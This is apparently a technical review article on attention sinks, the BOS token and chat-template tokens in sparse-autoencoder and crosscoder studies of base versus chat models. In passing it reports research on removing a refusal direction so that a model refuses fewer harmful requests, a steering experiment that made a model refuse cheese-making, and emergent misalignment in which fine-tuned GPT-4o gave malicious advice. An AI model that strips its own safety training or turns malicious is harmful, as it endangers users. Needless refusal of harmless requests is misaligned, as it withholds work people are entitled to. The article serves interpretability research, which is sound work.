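The functional argument is that the model needs a sink for its computation but doesn't use it to represent content, so researchers studying what the model represents can safely skip it.

To follow how a sink forms, it helps to split attention into three vectors. A head computes a query at the attending position and a key at each position it can attend to, and the match between the two gives the score. It then adds up a third kind of vector, the values, using the attention weights. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun and colleagues, traces the process through Llama 2 7B in roughly these steps:

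1. At position 0 each early attention block applies the same linear map in every prompt, as in the proof above. The result points towards a particular direction to which a feed-forward block in the second layer is unusually sensitive.
2. In a few coordinates, that block's output grows with the square of the vector's component along this direction. It writes massive values into those coordinates.
3. Later blocks add amounts to these coordinates that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive values persist through the middle of the network.
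4. Before each attention block, normalisation divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. The massive coordinates survive this and everything else shrinks to almost nothing.
5. Each head computes its key from the normalised vector, so the key is nearly constant. In many heads, the queries from other positions match this key better than they match ordinary keys, and the position becomes a sink.
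6. Near the end of the network, another block writes values of opposite sign and cancels the massive activation.

A numerical example illustrates step 4. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, and normalisation rescales every vector to a length of 64, the square root of 4,096. If all coordinates of an ordinary vector have magnitude 0.2, its length is 12.8 and normalisation turns each 0.2 into 1. If two of those coordinates are instead 1,500 and 2,000, the length is about 2,500 and normalisation shrinks each remaining 0.2 to 0.005. Any information in those remaining coordinates is still in the residual stream, but the values that reach the attention block are about 200 times smaller than in the ordinary vector.

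Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in a similar way. In the early layers, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, which leaves it almost as isolated as the first token. After normalisation, the vectors of these tokens are almost identical to the first token's. The functional argument therefore extends to sinks inside a text, which the proof of constancy does not cover, though there is evidence that some sinks vary with content.

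Other models form sinks in other ways. Shi and colleagues locate the whole jump in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and find that the sink strengthens in layer 8. GPT-2 uses a learned offset in its queries, which lines up with a signal that marks the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* by altering one component at a time. When they set the first token's own learned vector to zero, the sink kept 99.7% of its attention. When they gave the first token the position vector of the second, only 3% remained. GPT-2's sink therefore depends on the token's position and hardly at all on which token it is. They also point out that, for each part GPT-2 uses, there are architectures that lack it and still develop sinks, which suggests that the different mechanisms serve a common need.

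That need arises because softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one. For example, if the BOS token scores 8 and 100 ordinary tokens score 0 in a head that detects apostrophes, the BOS token receives about 97% of the weight. If an apostrophe then appears with a score of 14, it receives more than 99%. Barbero and colleagues describe a head like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. The BOS token also has the shortest value vector, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it attends there.

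*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink to solve a simple task, which is to output the average of all preceding tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model that solves it almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the BOS token at every unmarked position. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights need not add up to one, and a model can solve the task with no attention on the BOS token at unmarked positions. The BOS token carries no content in this task by construction, so the need for a sink does not depend on what the sink contains.

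The theorem concerns a toy task, but experiments on full language models support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues also trained a version of their 7-billion-parameter model with a gate on each attention head, which lets the model reduce the head's output depending on the current token. Their measure of sinks fell from 46% to 6.4%, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186, while prediction quality stayed the same. With a gate that did not depend on the input, the sink measure was still 41%. Sinks seem to be largely unnecessary in models that can switch heads off directly.

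A model that has learned to use a sink, however, may not work without it. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and varied how the BOS token appeared in training. They measured the first-position sink and the prediction loss on 100 held-out texts, with and without a BOS token at the start.

| BOS token in training | Sink measure, with BOS | Sink measure, without BOS | Loss, with BOS | Loss, without BOS |
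|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first position | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| At the start of each document | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Never | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |

In the last row, the token before the text at test time was the same token that separated documents in training. The middle row also comes from a model whose tokens could attend only within their own document, so it is not perfectly comparable to the other two.

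In the first row, the loss is 2.69 with the BOS token and 7.56 without it. At 2.69, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. At 7.56, the number is about 1,900, and the model has more or less stopped working. The BOS token has this effect even though it holds no information about any of the texts. The other rows show that a model can do equally well without a BOS token if training hasn't made it depend on one, because whatever word comes first serves as the sink. A position can therefore be essential to the computation without holding any information about the prompt.

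The experiment doesn't show why the loss rises so much. Removing the BOS token takes away the sink, but it also gives the model a kind of input that was absent from its training. Barbero and colleagues favour an explanation they call over-mixing, in which attention blends information between positions until, after enough layers, the positions become hard to tell apart. A sink slows this by drawing attention weight away from the rest of the text. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much more strongly to other positions if the BOS token was missing. If their explanation is right, larger models should also have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion.

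Large models depend on the first token's vector too. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the BOS token. The share of heads with a sink dropped to zero, from 85% to 100% in most layers. Shi and colleagues zeroed some or all of the coordinates of the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B, from the layer of the massive activation onwards. Zeroing a tenth of them slightly improved the average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to 64.9, but zeroing all of them cut it to 37.9.

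Omitting the BOS token's vector from a dictionary's training data loses no information about the prompt, but deleting the token from the model's input may badly impair the model. Running a dictionary on positions it was never trained on and putting its outputs back into the model may do the same. Delisle and Tan did this with the dictionaries they had trained without long vectors. The prediction loss was 5.32 in GPT-2, against 4.11 with a standard dictionary, and 3.77 in Gemma-2-2B, against 3.04. Researchers who filter out vectors in training should keep the original vectors at those positions when they put the dictionary's outputs back into the model.

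A further weakness in the functional argument concerns refusal. Shi and colleagues repeated their test on a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. When they zeroed the first token's entire input to attention, the model's score on XSTest, a benchmark that penalises needless refusals, rose from 66 to 80, while its score on a test of harmful requests hardly changed. This is one result on one model, and it may be only a side effect of disturbing attention throughout the model. But although the BOS token is constant and so cannot help a model tell a harmful request from a harmless one, it may still affect how readily the model refuses in general.

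## The case that leaving them out hides how chat models work

The argument for including control tokens starts with the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Unlike the first token, these can reflect the whole prompt. Pretraining text rarely contains a chat template, so pretraining does little to teach a base model any specific computation at the end-of-turn marker. Chat training teaches the model to stop continuing the user's text there and start answering as an assistant. If much of what chat training adds is computed at these template tokens, a dictionary that excludes them has no latents for those additions, however well it reconstructs activations at other tokens.

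Two predictions follow. Latents specific to the chat model should often be active on template tokens, and chat-model activations at those tokens alone should recover a good part of the chat model's behaviour. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues tested both predictions in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, using the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

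### Finding latents that only the chat model has

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the residual stream at layer 13 of 26, using a mixture of web text and conversations. If b is the length of a latent's base direction and c the length of its chat direction, their score for the latent is

Δ = ½ + (c − b) / (2 × max(b, c))

The score is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has zero length. A latent counts as chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

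Their first crosscoder used the standard L1 penalty, which charges each latent its strength times (b + c). It produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them were artefacts. The penalty creates these in two ways:

- If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, a short base direction can cost more in penalty than it saves in reconstruction error. Training then cuts it to zero, and the latent looks chat-only.
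- A concept that both models share can split into two latents. One latent with two directions of length 1, active at strength 5, costs 5 × 2 = 10. Two latents with one direction each cost 5 + 5, which is also 10. Nothing in the loss favours the shared version, and the chat half of a split pair looks chat-only.

To detect both problems, they scaled each latent's chat direction by a multiplier β, fitted to explain as much as possible of the base model's activations, and fitted a second multiplier for the chat model's. The ratio of the base multiplier to the chat multiplier should be near 0 for a chat-only latent and near 1 for a shared one. They computed this ratio once for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and once for the part it misses. Many of the supposedly chat-only latents had ratios like those of shared latents.

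A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch, an average of 100 per position. Short directions are no longer penalised, and a split concept takes up two of the active places instead of one. This crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, but most passed the check. Crosscoders trained with the L1 penalty on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same artefacts, so the problem isn't specific to Gemma.

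### Where the chat-only latents are active

Of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, about 54 (40%) are active mainly on template tokens, and about 90 (67%) have at least a third of their activations there. A single question and answer of 300 tokens in Gemma's format contains only about ten template tokens (3%), and web text contains none. Minder and colleagues don't give the same percentages for shared latents, which would show how unusual these figures are. They do report that most of the latents with the lowest ratios, the ones most specific to the chat model, are active mainly on template tokens.

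The table orders some of their examples by the share of activations on template tokens. The numbers after the prompts are peak strengths.

| Latent | What it responds to | Example prompts | Share on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14350 | False statements by the user | Eiffel Tower in Texas: 48; in Paris: 0 | 16% |
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?": 76; "Why are men so evil?": 0 | 27% |
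| 2138 | Questions about the model's feelings and experiences | "When were you scared?": 57; "When are people scared?": 16 | 28% |
| 20384 | Stereotypes about groups | "Why are men so evil?": 54; "How to build a bomb?": 0 | 32% |
| 62019 | False statements by the user | | 48% |
| 54087 | Requests to rewrite a text | A question about Bern: 0; a request to paraphrase that question: 60 | 59% |
| 4622 | Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe: 82; a one-sentence recipe: 0 | 93% |
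| 38009 | A refusal the model has already given | | 97% |

The most striking latents, those for harmful requests, false statements and questions about feelings, are among the least dependent on the template. Between 72% and 84% of their activity falls on tokens outside it, mostly the user's words. A dictionary trained on conversations with the template positions left out could still learn them.

Leaving out the template tokens would do more harm in the last rows. Latent 4622 tracks how much detail the user wants, which plainly matters for the reply, and it is almost inactive outside the template. Latent 38009 is nearly as confined to the template, but it activates after a refusal, so it can't have caused that refusal. Of the two latents for false statements, one activates mostly on the user's words and the other much more on the template. That would fit a model that first detects the falsehood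 and then carries the result forward to where its reply begins.

Steering experiments confirm that some of these directions influence replies. Minder and colleagues added the direction of latent 70149 to the chat model's activations while it processed "How do I make cheese?". The model said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions, but then gave some general information. Adding latent 20384 at five times that strength made the model warn about stereotypes before it discussed cheese. But they added the directions across the whole input, so the experiment doesn't show that template positions matter more than the others.

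### Chat activations at the template tokens only

Their patching test separates the positions. It has four steps:

1. Take 512 conversations with requests from a public dataset and replies written by the chat model.
2. Run the base model and the chat model on the same text, and record both models' vectors at layer 13.
3. Combine them, with the chat model's vectors at template tokens and the base model's vectors everywhere else.
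4. Feed the combination into the chat model's remaining layers, and measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the intact chat model.

The divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens of the reply. Minder and colleagues left out the first token because the model predicts it from the last template token, where the combination already contains the chat model's own vector, so the divergence there would be close to zero almost by construction.

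These numbers mean little without a baseline. With base vectors at every position, the divergence was 0.282 over full replies and 1.047 over the early tokens. The share of the gap that an intervention closes is

1 − (divergence with the intervention) / (divergence with base vectors everywhere)

For the template tokens, this gives 15% over full replies (1 − 0.239/0.282) and 52% over the early tokens (1 − 0.507/1.047). The table's other rows come from adding crosscoder latents to the base vectors at all positions. Two of them use the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, split into a more and a less chat-specific half.

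| What the later layers receive | Gap closed, full replies | Gap closed, tokens 2–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base vectors plus the less chat-specific half | 5% | 6% |
| Chat vectors at template tokens, base vectors elsewhere | 15% | 52% |
| Base vectors plus the more chat-specific half | 18% | 50% |
| Base vectors plus the whole difference the crosscoder reconstructs | 59% | 78% |

Using chat vectors at a handful of template positions therefore has about as much effect as adding 1,588 latents at every position. The early result also shows that the later layers use information from the template positions. The model predicts tokens 2 to 10 from the reply tokens just before them, and those positions all hold base vectors, so the chat vectors can affect these predictions only through attention in the later layers.

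The claim is much weaker over full replies. Minder and colleagues conclude that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated in the template tokens, though they note that a good deal of the gap remains. Their figures support that conclusion for the opening of a reply, but not for chat behaviour in general, since 85% of the gap remains over the whole reply. One reason may be that the text already written shows what kind of text it is, so the vectors along the reply supply most of what the later layers need.

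The test also covers only the layers up to and including layer 13. The unmodified base and chat models differ by 0.482 over full replies and 1.69 over the early tokens. Running base vectors alone through the chat model's upper layers reduces these differences to 0.282 and 1.047, a drop of about 40% in both cases. That drop comes from changes in the upper layers, and the test can't attribute it to any position.

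KL divergence is an imperfect measure of behaviour, too. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found the tokens where two models' predictions differed most and sampled each model's continuations from there. The differences were mostly low-level, such as whether mathematics was wrapped in single or double dollar signs, or whether a list of options used headings or bold type. Closing half of the gap in KL divergence therefore may not recover half of the behaviour that users would recognise as the assistant's.

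### Is the base model just confused by the markers?

A base model may have been trained on few or no turn markers, so the vectors it computes at them may be close to meaningless. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when prompted in chat format, and attributes this to the model's inability to parse the template's special tokens. Minder and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama, where some template tokens have very different embeddings, the learned vectors from which the residual stream starts. They replaced three of the markers with line breaks or hash signs before training their Llama crosscoders.

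This partly undermines both findings. A latent could look chat-only at a template token because the base model has nothing usable there, even if the base model represents the same concept well at the user's words. In the patching test, chat vectors could help because they remove a corrupted input, regardless of what they contain about the conversation. A model can depend heavily on a position that holds no information about the prompt, as with the BOS token.

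Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The end-of-turn marker is the same token in every conversation, so a latent that reflected only the chat model's familiarity with it would be active in every conversation. Latent 54087 is inactive when the user asks about Bern but strongly active when the user asks for a paraphrase of that question, and most of its activity is on template tokens. Information about the request has evidently reached those positions in the chat model. It remains unclear how much of the 52% comes from such information and how much from repairing positions that the base model handles badly.

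Two experiments that Minder and colleagues don't report would help to separate these. The first would repeat the test with role labels that a base model knows from ordinary text, such as "User:" and "Assistant:". *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* suggests a related comparison, in which the base model first sees a few examples in a matching format, but doesn't carry it out. The second would patch an equal number of ordinary positions as a control, such as the last few words of the user's message. If those closed nearly as much of the gap, the template would not be special.

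Researchers studying what chat training added have to rule out the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat markers as an explanation. Those studying only the chat model can mostly ignore this problem, because that model was trained on the markers and has selective latents there. For them, the case against exclusion depends more on latents like 4622 than on the comparison with the base model.

### What the patched vectors carry

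The chat model's vector at a template token is the product of 14 layers (the numbering starts at 0) that could attend to the whole prompt up to that point. Patching it therefore brings in more than some fixed instruction to behave like an assistant. It also brings in whatever the chat model has gathered from the user's text, perhaps including the topic, the tone and the requested length. The test can't tell a position where the model collects such information from one where it decides what to do with it. (Leong and colleagues address that distinction for refusal.)

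Qwen-Image, an image generator, offers a parallel outside chat. It reads its prompt through a chat-trained language model, and its encoder discards the fixed opening of the template but keeps the closing tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that these closing tokens hold part of the prompt's meaning, even though the tokens themselves are the same for every prompt.

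Even if the template positions only summarize the request and the decision happens elsewhere, that summary is part of how the model works, and a dictionary trained without those positions would not contain it. But some of the same information would still be visible at the user's words, so excluding the template positions loses less than the patching result alone suggests.

Minder and colleagues also treat all template tokens as one group. Without a system message, the user header's vectors are the same in every conversation, so patching them could add only a constant signal that a chat is under way. Any information about the request would have to come from the tokens after the user's message. Patching the header and these later tokens separately would be an easy extension of the experiment and would show how much each contributes.

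### Evidence from difference-SAEs and other crosscoders

The 134 latents give an incomplete picture of what changed. A simpler method trains an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' vectors:

d = x(chat) − x(base)

Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary uses all its latents to represent the change. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared such a difference-SAE with their crosscoder at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The difference-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, against 60% for the crosscoder. They then patched in only the part of the difference that each dictionary had failed to reconstruct. That closed 30% of the gap for the difference-SAE and 60% for the crosscoder, so the part the crosscoder missed mattered as much to the predictions as the part it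 reconstructed. The shares can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive.

Size doesn't explain the advantage. A difference-SAE with only 2,304 latents, fewer than a thirtieth of the crosscoder's number, still closed 82%.

The 40% and 67% figures are therefore uncertain, since they describe only the part of the change that the crosscoder turned into chat-only latents. Crosscoders may also favour latents at template tokens. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, more than a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. A chat-only latent therefore has to be useful often to be learned. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and they reproduced the effect in a toy model where features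 compete for limited space. Template tokens occur in every conversation, so a latent that is active there has an advantage.

Dumas and colleagues report that the chat-specific latents of their difference-SAE don't show this bias towards frequent activity, but they don't break those latents down by position, which would have been a good check on the crosscoder's figures. The check would need care, because a difference-SAE could be more exposed than a crosscoder to the unfamiliarity problem. If the base model's vector at a marker is badly wrong, the difference there is large, and squared error gives large differences the most weight.

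Work in 2026 has mostly developed these methods further without repeating the template test. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with difference-SAEs on a 360-million-parameter model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains BatchTopK crosscoders on pairs of chat models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. These pairs are promising for the template question because each model has learned its own markers, so the markers should not be unfamiliar input.

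The evidence for the template's role comes from one layer of one small model, and other layers may well differ. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model, one after another, with those of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the mixed model followed instructions, but at early stages it answered the question "Who trained you?" with "ChatGPT by OpenAI". It identified itself as Google's Gemma only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. A study at layer 13 would probably miss what those later layers add, at template tokens or elsewhere.

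### Dictionaries trained without the template

The obvious way to test what exclusion hides is to train the same crosscoder twice, with and without template positions, and compare the chat-only latents. None of these experiments tests this directly, but two results come close.

Minder and colleagues examined another group's L1 crosscoder, which was trained on the same models and layer as theirs but on conversations that did not use Gemma's official template. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest the missing template as one explanation for the difference. The other crosscoder was also less than a quarter the size of theirs, which could also lower the share, and the L1 penalty inflates both counts.

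The second result points the other way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a base model and a fine-tuned version from Anthropic's Claude family. When they removed all chat transcripts from its training text, the number of exclusive features fell by only about 20%. One would expect a larger fall if most of what chat training adds were visible only at the boundary between speakers. But their crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, so many of its exclusive features may have been artefacts that would appear whatever the text. Removing the transcripts also removed the users' requests and the assistant's replies along with the markers, so even a large fall would not have shown that losing the markers caused it.

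## The case that training text matters more than excluded positions

A third view is that the choice of training text matters much more than which positions are excluded. Most public dictionaries were trained on web pages, books and code, which rarely contain requests to an assistant and never contain an assistant's refusals. On this view, these dictionaries miss chat behaviour because their training text contains almost none of it, and excluding a few marker positions makes little further difference.

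A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training tends to keep the ones that most reduce the average squared error. If a concept occurs at a fraction p of positions, and its latent reduces the error by g each time, the average reduction is p × g per position. Suppose that requests for dangerous instructions occupy one position in a million in web text, and that a latent for them would reduce the error by 10 units each time, or 0.00001 per position on average. A latent for a punctuation habit that reduces the error by only 0.1 units, but at one position in 1,000, gives ten times the average reduction. In chat text where the dangerous requests occupy one position in 1,000, their latent would reduce the error by an average of 0.01 per position, easily enough for training to keep it.

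If training text matters more than excluded positions, changing the text alone should alter a dictionary a lot, while dropping positions alone should alter it little. Researchers have tested the effect of the text fairly well, but hardly anyone has tested the effect of dropping positions.

### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

Some early evidence seems to count against the third view. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, 2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions, then swapped the SAEs within each pair. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the prediction loss was 1.70 with no SAE, 1.78 with the chat model's own SAE and 1.80 with the base model's. Setting the layer's activations to zero raised it to 10.37. But the base model's SAE used more active latents per position (126 against 101) and explained less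 of the variance (61% against 69%).

All of these dictionaries were trained on the Pile, however, and most of the tests used the Pile too, without a chat template. The experiment shows that changing the model matters little when the text stays the same. In a smaller test on about 50 instructions and Mistral's own replies, the base dictionary again did about as well as the chat dictionary. Both reconstructed activations less accurately than on the Pile, which suggests that the text matters.

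Transfer sometimes fails, as it did on the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise concludes that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning, although some latents may carry over even when overall performance is poor.

Kissane and colleagues also had to filter their scores by norm, because each dictionary reconstructed the other model's longest vectors so badly that the errors spread through later layers. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, these vectors made up about 0.2% of positions, and nearly all were BOS tokens or line breaks.

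Training the base dictionary for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations made it perform about as well as a chat dictionary trained on 800 million tokens, with no activations filtered out of the scores. Only about 11,000 of those 5 million vectors would have been outliers, so a dictionary can apparently learn nearly constant vectors from few examples. Activations at the template tokens after a user's message vary with the request, so a dictionary may need many more examples to learn them.

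### The refusal direction with two training texts

The same four researchers then kept the model fixed and changed the training text. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a middle layer of the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Each used 400 million tokens, one from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They put both texts into Qwen's chat template, treating each Pile document as a user message, so both SAEs had template tokens in their training data.

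They compared the dictionaries on the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In the earlier notation, with z for the model's vector, h for the latent strengths and D for their directions, the true and reconstructed versions are

r = mean(z | harmful) − mean(z | harmless)

r̂ = [mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)] D

The dictionary's constant offset cancels in the subtraction, so the reconstructed direction is a weighted sum of latent directions. The weights show which latents distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers used 64 pairs of instructions and took every vector from the last position of the prompt, which is a template token.

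The dictionary trained on conversations did better on every measure:

- Its reconstruction pointed in a direction closer to the true one, although it used fewer active latents on chat text (57 per position against 75).
- One of its latents approximated the refusal direction so well that it took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better.
- When the researchers removed that latent's direction from the model at every layer and position, the model refused fewer of 100 harmful requests than when they removed the best latent from the Pile dictionary. It worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

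Even a version trained only on users' instructions, with 100 million tokens and no replies, reconstructed the direction better than the Pile dictionary.

They also trained dictionaries on the base model with each text. The base-model dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. This is the best evidence for the third view, because the choice of text made more difference than the choice of model.

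The comparison provides much less evidence about dropping positions, because both dictionaries kept the template tokens. Changing the text also changed how many template tokens each dictionary received. If each 300-token exchange or 1,024-token Pile document had ten template tokens, 400 million tokens would include about 13 million template tokens in the conversations and 4 million in the Pile. The chat dictionary may therefore have trained on more of the kind of position that the test used.

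The refusal latent counts against the claim that positions hardly matter. In the chat dictionary, it was active mostly on the control tokens at the end of harmful requests. The closest latent in the Pile dictionary was more often active on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". If the researchers had removed template positions from the training data, the chat dictionary would have lost most of the examples it could learn its refusal latent from. The text and the positions both seem to have mattered, because the conversations supplied harmful requests and the model represented them most distinctly at the template tokens.

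### A persona latent from web text

OpenAI's work on personas shows that a dictionary can find important chat behaviour even when its training data contains no chat text or template tokens. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect advice on car maintenance, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. One such model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

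They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using documents from its pretraining distribution. They then used it to compare the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on 44 test prompts and average each latent's strength over all tokens except those of the system message.
2. Select the 1,000 latents whose average strength rose most.
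3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations at every token, and measure how often the answers become malicious.
4. Subtract the most effective directions from the fine-tuned models, and check that the malicious answers become rarer.

Ten latents stood out, and Wang and colleagues call the strongest the "toxic persona" latent. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in conversations on offensive passages and prompts that ask the model to play an unrestrained character. The rise in its strength separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the fine-tuning experiments the researchers examined. Its strength also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the test for malicious answers.

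The result refutes a strong version of the third view, that web text cannot supply latents for chat behaviour. It also counts against the idea that studying a model's persona requires training on the template positions. The likely explanation is that the persona came from pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthened it. Novels, interviews and forum posts contain many unpleasant characters, so a dictionary trained on such text can learn a latent for them. Refusals by an assistant are much rarer in such text.

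Scale probably helped too. The OpenAI dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the dictionaries in the refusal experiment and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 340 times as many. A larger dictionary can include latents for rarer concepts, by the p × g argument.

The comparison was also easy in some respects. Both models had already had chat training, so any ordinary assistant behaviour they shared would largely cancel out. Wang and colleagues note that they knew what misbehaviour to look for, that a grader model could detect it easily and that the fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders. Such a search can also only return latents in the dictionary, so finding one persona doesn't show how many others it missed.

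Dumas and colleagues had less success with a base-model SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and they list the template tokens among the possible causes. The two cases differ in too many ways to attribute the failure to the template. Gemma 2 2B is far smaller, and chat training changes a base model more broadly than a short fine-tuning run changes a chat model. The template is still a plausible cause, because a base model is unfamiliar with the chat markers, while both of OpenAI's models were already familiar with the chat format.

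### Three ways to train a dictionary on a chat model

A more recent paper, *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, ICML 2026), measures reconstruction at the special tokens directly. It proposes a method called FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training) and compares three ways to prepare the training text for SAEs on seven Llama and Qwen chat models, using about 41 million tokens for each SAE.

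| Method | Text | How the text enters the model | Template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web blocks | The Pile | Joined end to end and cut every 2,048 tokens | None |
| Chat blocks | Conversations | Joined end to end and cut every 2,048 tokens | Very probably |
| FAST | The same conversations | One at a time, up to 8,192 tokens | Yes |

The claim is qualified with "very probably" because the 2025 version, *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, describes block training on chat data as introducing special tokens but doesn't repeat this when it defines the baseline.

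For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the squared error at special tokens was about 36.7 with web blocks, 2.8 with chat blocks and 1.6 with FAST (reported as base-2 logarithms of 5.20, 1.51 and 0.65). Switching from web to chat text reduced this error by a factor of 13, and feeding in whole conversations, as FAST does, reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. Over all tokens, the same steps reduced the error by factors of only 1.4 and 1.06.

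Qwen2.5-7B is not typical, so its result is weaker support for the third view than it looks. The next table shows the same calculation for a middle layer of each model, using standard SAEs with eight times as many latents as the layer has coordinates.

| Chat model | Reduction in special-token error, web blocks to chat blocks | Reduction in special-token error, chat blocks to FAST |
|---|---|---|
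| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 times | 18.5 times |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 times | 4.3 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9 times | 1.8 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

In five of the seven models, switching to whole conversations helped more than switching from web text to chat text, so something other than the subject matter has a large effect.

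Li and colleagues attribute FAST's advantage over block training to the unrelated text in each block. The tokens of one conversation can attend to the end of the previous one, and they argue that this adds noise to training. When they put 512 unrelated tokens in front of each conversation, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training updates fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, it dropped from 0.50 to 0.28 at the first step. They also ruled out FAST's longer length limit as an explanation, since FAST did almost as well when they cut conversations at 2,048 tokens.

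Another possible explanation involves the first token. Qwen has no BOS token, so a conversation processed on its own has a turn marker at position 0, where massive activations usually arise. In joined blocks, most conversations start in the middle, and position 0 holds whatever token follows the cut. FAST therefore gives the dictionary many more examples of a turn marker at position 0, and reconstructing these markers well improves its test score because the test uses separate conversations. This would fit the larger gains in Qwen than in Llama. The experiment with unrelated text can't show which explanation is right, because the added tokens also push the turn marker away from position 0.

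### Do the dictionaries fail at tokens they never saw?

Dictionaries trained on web text have high squared error at special tokens in several Qwen models, but the effect on the models' predictions is usually much smaller. Li and colleagues measured this effect for JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active only above a learned threshold. With web-block dictionaries, the KL divergence at special tokens was below 0.05 in six of the seven models. In the seventh, Qwen2.5 3B, it was about 0.16, and FAST reduced it to about 0.001.

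A lower squared error can come with a higher KL divergence. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, FAST's squared error at special tokens was 37 times lower than that of chat blocks, but its KL divergence was about 50 times higher (0.0015 against 0.00003), though both divergences are tiny. Much of the squared error probably lies in directions that later layers hardly use, or in the length of a few vectors, so a big improvement in reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary has recovered anything important about the conversation.

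A small divergence is also weak evidence that a dictionary explains these tokens. Some of the JumpReLU dictionaries reconstruct activations almost perfectly, but this is easy for a dictionary that uses many latents at once. A researcher would still have to check whether the latents active at an end-of-turn marker mean anything. The Pile dictionary in the refusal experiment was trained on text that included template tokens, but it still took dozens of its latents to match one latent from the chat dictionary.

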